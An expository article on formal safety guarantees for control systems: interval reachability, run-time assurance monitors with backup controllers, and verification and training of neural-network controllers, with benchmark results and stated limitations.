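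If an over-approximation of the reachable set overlaps the unsafe states, the system may or may not be able to reach them. To help determine which, Abate and colleagues ran the system's equations backwards in time to find a second box that lies entirely inside the reachable set. If this inner box contains an unsafe state, the system can reach that state. The inner box can shrink to nothing as time passes, and the method then gives no answer.

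### Regions a system never leaves

The embedding system can also give guarantees with no time limit. If its lower corner starts by moving up and its upper corner by moving down, the box keeps shrinking, and no trajectory can leave the starting box, whatever the disturbance. Control theorists call such a region robustly forward invariant. The corners eventually approach an equilibrium, which defines a smaller region with the same property. Finding this equilibrium means solving two equations for each variable of the original system, which is usually manageable.

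In one of Abate and Coogan's examples, a disturbance between −2 and 2 acts on a system with two variables. The equilibrium gives a box in which x₁ stays within 1.37 of zero and x₂ within 1.95. All trajectories approach this box, wherever they start.

They also applied the method to a system's equations run backwards in time, which gives a box that trajectories can't enter from outside. For another two-variable system, they found an outer box extending 1.36 from zero on each axis and an inner one extending 0.59. Whatever the disturbance, a trajectory that starts between the two boxes stays there.

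### Checking a controller while it runs

Run-time assurance divides control between two controllers. The performance controller does the job well but has no proof of safety. It may be a person, a complicated program or a neural network. The backup controller does something simple that engineers can prove safe. The safety layer, or monitor, switches to the backup before the system becomes unsafe. Engineers can then change the performance controller without repeating the safety proof.

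Hobbs and colleagues describe how a student pilot passed out during a tight turn in an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A system that engineers had added to the jets in 2014 then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The pilot was the performance controller in this example. Predicting the path of one known manoeuvre is relatively simple, but if disturbances can push a machine off course, the monitor has to quickly bound all its possible paths.

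Abate and Coogan (2020), in *Enforcing Safety at Runtime for Systems with Disturbances*, used mixed monotonicity to keep a machine safe while it runs. Their backup controller can keep the machine inside a small safe region indefinitely. Always staying there would be restrictive, so they let the machine leave as long as the backup controller could bring it back within a fixed time, whatever the disturbance. To check this, a monitor simulates the embedding system for the backup controller from the current state, which gives a box containing every state the machine could reach at each moment. If the whole box fits inside the safe region at some point before the time limit, the backup controller is certain to be able to bring the machine back in time.

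The monitor can also adjust an action instead of replacing it. It treats the margin by which the box fits as a barrier function, whose value must stay at zero or above. The margin may shrink, but the allowed rate falls as it nears zero. Among the actions that satisfy this rule for every possible disturbance, the monitor picks the one closest to the performance controller's proposal. If no action qualifies, the backup takes over.

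Abate and Coogan tested the design in a simulation of three vehicles in a line. The state consisted of the three speeds and the two gaps between neighbours, and disturbances of up to 0.1 acted on each vehicle's acceleration. Both gaps had to stay below 8 units, and the researchers ignored collisions. The backup controller pulled the vehicles together as if springs connected them, and could return them to its safe region within one second. The performance controller applied a preset pattern of forces regardless of the gaps.

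Over four simulated seconds, the vehicles left the small safe region but always stayed where the backup could have brought them back in time. But each decision took 0.54 seconds on average, and the simulation needed one every 0.01 seconds, so the monitor was 54 times too slow for real vehicles at that rate. Faster software than the general-purpose MATLAB tool might close much of this gap. A larger problem is that the monitor computes the margin from all 32 corners of the five-dimensional box, and the number of corners doubles with each extra variable.

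A controller can also use barrier functions to guide a robot through a task written in LTL without dividing its surroundings into boxes. To make the robot always avoid an area, the controller keeps one function at zero or above. If the robot must eventually reach an area, the controller makes a function that starts below zero rise to zero within a limited time. It enforces these rules in the right order and resolves conflicts between them using Srinivasan and Coogan's ranking of barrier functions.

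### What the guarantee assumes

All these guarantees apply to a mathematical model, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that they no longer hold if the real machine differs significantly from it. Engineers can allow for model errors by treating them as extra disturbances, but the boxes then grow and the monitor intervenes more often. The disturbances also have to stay within their stated limits. In the vehicle example, a push of 0.2 would void the proof. Finally, the backup controller's safe region needs its own proof, and the brakes or motors have to carry out the backup's commands.

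More recently, Galarza-Jimenez, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) try to relax the first assumption. In *Trajectory-Based Safety of Monotone Systems*, they construct barrier functions from recordings of a system's behaviour, without knowing its equations. The recorded behaviour doesn't have to be safe. Their method relies on the ordering of trajectories in a monotone system, which means that one recorded trajectory limits where others can go. In tests on population and traffic models, it needed only a few recordings. The user still has to know that the system is monotone and, if there are disturbances, how strongly it can react to them.

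## Safety guarantees for systems run by neural networks

Run-time assurance can keep a machine safe by overriding its neural network. Since 2023, Coogan and his colleagues have also tried to prove that the network itself controls the machine safely. The network takes in the system's state, such as a vehicle's position and speed, and outputs a control action. Engineers often train such a network to imitate a slower controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step, because the network needs much less computing power once trained. But training on examples does not guarantee how the network will behave in other situations, and a small change in its input can greatly change its output.

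### Why the loop is harder than the network

A safety proof has to bound the network's output for a range of inputs, which several algorithms already do well. It also has to bound how the system's state changes over time, as each output changes the state and the new state becomes the network's next input. The bounds on the whole system can be useless even when the bounds on the network alone are good.

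In an invented example, the system x′ = x + u starts with x between −1 and 1, and the controller u = −2x stands in for a neural network. The output u therefore starts between −2 and 2. A calculation that uses only this range allows x = 1 and u = 2 together, although the controller would output −2 at x = 1. When the bounds on x are −r and r, the upper bound rises at the rate r + 2r = 3r, so the bounds grow as e^(3t) and reach about ±20 at t = 1. Substituting −2x for u gives x′ = −x, so the true range shrinks as e^(−t) and lies between about −0.37 and 0.37 at t = 1.

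### Joining network bounds to an embedding system

In *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023), Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan bound the network's output with CROWN, an algorithm that other researchers published in 2018. A neural network alternates weighted sums with a simple nonlinear function, commonly ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. CROWN calculates the range of inputs each ReLU can receive and encloses the function between two straight lines over that range. If an input z is between −1 and 1, for instance, the output lies between 0 and (z + 1)/2. Combining these lines layer by layer gives two linear formulas in the system's state that bound the network's output.

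The formulas keep track of how the output depends on the state. Suppose CROWN bounds the output of a network in the invented example between −2x − 0.1 and −2x + 0.1. Then x′ is between −x − 0.1 and −x + 0.1, and the limits on x shrink towards −0.1 and 0.1.

Jafarpour and colleagues use CROWN's bounds to move the corners of a box in an embedding system, and rerun CROWN as the box changes. To move a variable's upper limit, they only need the network's output at states where the variable is at that limit. In the invented example, this is enough to restore the link between the state and the controller's output, because when x = r the controller can only output −2r.

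They tested this edge-by-edge method on a simulated car-like vehicle. Its network had two hidden layers of 100 neurons, and they trained it on 1.3 million examples from an optimisation-based controller that steers around a circular obstacle. The boxes were much smaller than those computed using the network's full output range, and took about as long to compute. Rerunning CROWN separately for each variable took much longer and hardly improved the result.

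### What "interaction-aware" adds

With more than one variable, looking at one edge at a time can still lose part of the link. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, illustrate this with a linear system:

- x₁′ = −2x₁ + x₂
- x₂′ = x₁ − 2x₂ + u
- u = −3x₁ − 3x₂

The aim is to find a box that the system never leaves, with x₁ within a of zero and x₂ within b of zero. No box passes the test when it uses the full range of u, even though the system is stable with or without the controller.

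The edge-by-edge method does better. At x₂ = b, it finds that x₁ can raise x₂′ by up to a through the physics and by up to 3a through the controller. It adds these to get a worst case of 4a − 5b. But a positive x₁ raises x₂′ through the physics and lowers it through the controller, so the two effects always partly cancel. The interaction-aware method combines them before looking for the worst case. This gives x₂′ = −2x₁ − 5x₂, which is at most 2a − 5b on that edge. The box can now be up to 2.5 times as wide in x₁ as in x₂, instead of 1.25 times. (With either method, a must also be at least half of b.)

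For nonlinear physics, Jafarpour and colleagues replace the fixed coefficients with ranges for how strongly each variable and the control action affect each rate of change. The ranges widen as the box grows. In a vehicle test, the basic interaction-aware method was more accurate than the edge-by-edge method over short periods but lost accuracy over longer ones. The proof that the interaction-aware method is always at least as tight as the edge-by-edge method covers only linear physics. Combining both methods at each instant gave tighter boxes than either alone.

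### Benchmark results from 2023

Jafarpour and colleagues compared their software, ReachMM, with two other tools, POLAR and JuliaReach, on problems from ARCH-COMP, an annual comparison of verification software:

- For a car that had to keep a safe distance for five seconds, ReachMM took 0.40 seconds, POLAR 1.39 and JuliaReach 0.26.
- For a spacecraft that had to obey a speed limit while docking, ReachMM took 0.24 seconds and POLAR 43.7. JuliaReach did not attempt this problem.
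- For an oscillating mechanical system that had to reach a target region, ReachMM took 5.59 seconds, POLAR 0.14 and JuliaReach 0.69.

ReachMM could not prove the requirements in the remaining ARCH-COMP problems, because they covered long periods and the excess in its boxes built up.

Its advantage was clearest on large systems. The researchers bounded the motion of a line of vehicles over 1.5 seconds, with four state variables per vehicle. The table gives the run times in seconds.

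| Vehicles | State variables | Edge-by-edge | Interaction-aware | POLAR | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 9.35 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.40 | 1.37 | 14.2 | 12.6 |
| 9 | 36 | 0.57 | 3.14 | 43.4 | 59.9 |
| 20 | 80 | 1.00 | 9.74 | 316 | no result |
| 50 | 200 | 2.42 | 46.4 | 4,256 | no result |

POLAR and JuliaReach even had a slightly easier version of the problem, without disturbances or limits on acceleration. However, only the leading vehicle had a neural network, and that network had four inputs. The other vehicles followed it using a simple formula, so the test doesn't show that the method can handle a network with 200 inputs. The comparison with the other tools also covers speed but not tightness.

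### Splitting boxes where it helps

A standard way to tighten the bounds is to split a box into smaller ones and bound each separately. In *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023), Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan worked out when and where to split. They proved a limit on the error that depends on the width of the starting box, the looseness of the network bounds and the size of the disturbances. The limit can grow exponentially, at a rate that depends on how fast trajectories of the embedding system spread apart.

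At each control step, their software simulates a short part of the step and estimates how wide the box will be at the end. If the estimated width is too large, the software goes back and halves the box along every variable. It can reuse the original box's CROWN bounds for the pieces, which saves time because CROWN usually takes the most computation. But halving along every variable produces 16 pieces for a vehicle with four variables and 1,024 for a system with ten.

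Splitting only at the start took 4.27 seconds for 1.25 seconds of vehicle motion. Adaptive splitting took 3.33 seconds and gave a final box with 2 per cent less volume. A faster setting took 1.24 seconds, about as long as the motion itself, but its box had more than twice the volume. A monitor would have to be faster than this to look usefully far ahead.

In a simpler test, an object moved along a line for five steps. Harapanahalli and colleagues reported a run time of 0.83 seconds and a final area of 0.0075. ReachLP, the closest competing method, took 3.15 seconds and gave an area of 0.010. The interaction-aware paper repeats ReachLP's figures but gives 1.76 seconds and 0.0099 for its own software with the same splitting settings. By those figures, the software is still faster than ReachLP, but its final area is only slightly smaller.

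### Training a controller together with its proof

If a finished controller fails a check, engineers have to change the network and try again. In 2024, Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan released immrax, a toolbox that lets engineers train a network to pass the check. It can calculate many bounds in parallel on a graphics processor. The bounds are differentiable, so the software can calculate how each one would change if a weight in the network changed slightly. Training can then adjust the weights to improve the bounds, just as ordinary training adjusts them to reduce errors.

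Harapanahalli and Coogan applied this idea in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs* (2024). They trained controllers to keep a system inside a polytope, a region with flat sides, whatever the disturbance. The sides can be slanted, so they can limit a combination of variables, such as position plus speed. The method treats each combination as an extra variable and bounds the enlarged system with a box. As with an ordinary box, every limit must initially move inwards, and training adjusts the network until they all do.

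Extra variables can also tighten ordinary bounds. If position and speed are each between 0 and 1 but their sum is at most 0.5, then neither can exceed 0.5. Abate and Coogan had earlier calculated parallelograms separately and then taken their overlap, but with extra variables the bounds tighten one another throughout the calculation. In *Automatic and Scalable Safety Verification using Interval Reachability with Subspace Sampling*, Gould, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2025) automated this tightening step and proved that adding a variable never makes it less effective.

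Their method is fast but does not find the tightest possible limits. In a test on an oscillator with six extra variables, finding the tightest limits at every step took 23.6 seconds and gave a final size of 1.32. Their method took 0.03 seconds and gave 1.66. With two extra variables, both methods gave a final size of 29.4.

Gould and colleagues also tested lines of 3 to 12 vehicles, with 12 to 48 state variables and no neural networks. Plain boxes took less than 0.03 seconds to compute but could not prove that the vehicles would avoid an obstacle, while the tightened boxes could. For six vehicles, the tightened boxes took 1.97 seconds, compared with 5.56 for CORA, an established tool that uses more complex shapes. For twelve vehicles, CORA was faster, at 12.9 seconds against 35.0.

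### A controller for a ten-variable quadrotor

In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) trained a controller to make a system contracting, meaning that any two of its trajectories approach each other at a guaranteed rate. This helps the system follow a planned path, because its actual path converges to the plan. A second neural network learns how to measure the distance between trajectories, since they may move apart as measured by ordinary distance before they come together.

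To prove contraction, the researchers show that a quantity calculated from the physics and both networks is never positive in the chosen region. Whether the proof works can depend on how they write the formula for that quantity. In one of their examples, a standard formula gives a range of −5.75 to 1.5, which includes positive values. A rearranged formula has the same value at every state but gives a range of −5 to 0, so the proof works. The standard formula gives a wider range because it repeats the same terms more often and the calculation treats each appearance as independent, which is the same mistake as separating u from x in the invented example.

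For a system with ten variables, the quantity comes from a matrix with 100 entries, and the software finds a range for each entry. There are more than 10³⁰ matrices that combine the highest and lowest values of these entries, but a 1994 theorem by Jiří Rohn reduces the number to check to 1,024. The training score measures how far the worst of these matrices is from passing, and also includes a limit on the distance measure. When the score reaches zero, the proof is complete for the whole region, including states that never appeared in training.

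The test system was a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. Ten variables described its position and velocity in three dimensions, its thrust and three angles. The researchers first trained on a region 1 per cent of the final size in each direction and enlarged it each time the score reached zero. The final region allowed tilts of up to 22.5 degrees. Training took 644 seconds on a desktop computer with a graphics card.

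To follow a plan, the controller takes the planned control action and adds the network's output at the actual state minus its output at the planned state. In simulations, quadrotors that started at random points in the region converged to several looping paths.

The proof applies only while the quadrotor stays in the region, and some simulated quadrotors left it before returning. The paper gives a simple test for how close to the plan a quadrotor must start to guarantee that it stays inside. Even for a plan that hovers at the centre of the region, this test allows a combined starting error of only about 0.06 in the model's units, although the region extends 10 units in each direction. A more exact test might allow a larger error, but it requires a difficult search for shortest paths under the learned distance measure. The method also doesn't limit the control actions, so a real quadrotor's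 motors might not be able to carry them out. Harapanahalli and colleagues list both keeping the quadrotor in the region and limiting the control actions as future work.

### Use in checking other safety controllers

*Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (Ajeyemi, Jafarpour and Dall'Anese, 2025) uses the same approach for a different purpose. A controller based on barrier functions keeps a system safe but can leave it stuck away from its goal. Predicting this is slow because the controller solves an optimisation problem at every instant.

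The researchers train a neural network to imitate the controller and use an embedding system to bound the resulting system. They then widen the bounds by the maximum possible distance between the system's paths under the two controllers, so the bounds also hold for the original controller. The work comes from Boston University and the University of Colorado Boulder but is not fully independent of Coogan's group, since Jafarpour helped develop the method.

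### Scale, loose bounds and model error

The edge-by-edge method handled a system with 200 variables in under three seconds. The contraction proof is harder to scale because the number of matrices doubles with each extra variable and would pass a million at 20 variables. Doubling the number of neurons in every layer also increases CROWN's computation about eightfold. The networks in these tests had at most 256 neurons per layer and took in a few numbers describing the state. The proofs therefore don't cover a system that has to work out its position from camera images, unless engineers can separately bound the errors in that step.

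Splitting, extra variables and training for the proof all make loose bounds less of a problem, though each adds computing time. None guarantees a proof for every safe controller.

Besides treating model error as an extra disturbance, engineers can assign a range of possible values to each uncertain quantity. Gould and colleagues did this for a chemical reaction with six rates, each known only to within a factor of ten. Their bounds covered every combination of rates, but they held for only 0.04 units of time and relied on known chemical constraints.

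The theorems assume an exact solution of the embedding system, but the software used in the experiments approximates it in small time steps. A strict proof would also have to bound the resulting error.

### Public statements on safety

Coogan's public remarks on safety are about whether automated systems do what their designers want. In 2017 he spoke of "formal guarantees of performance", and in 2020 he said that systems should behave as the designer intended. His methods can guarantee only the intentions that the designer has written down as requirements. He has made no known public statement about the wider risks of AI or its governance.
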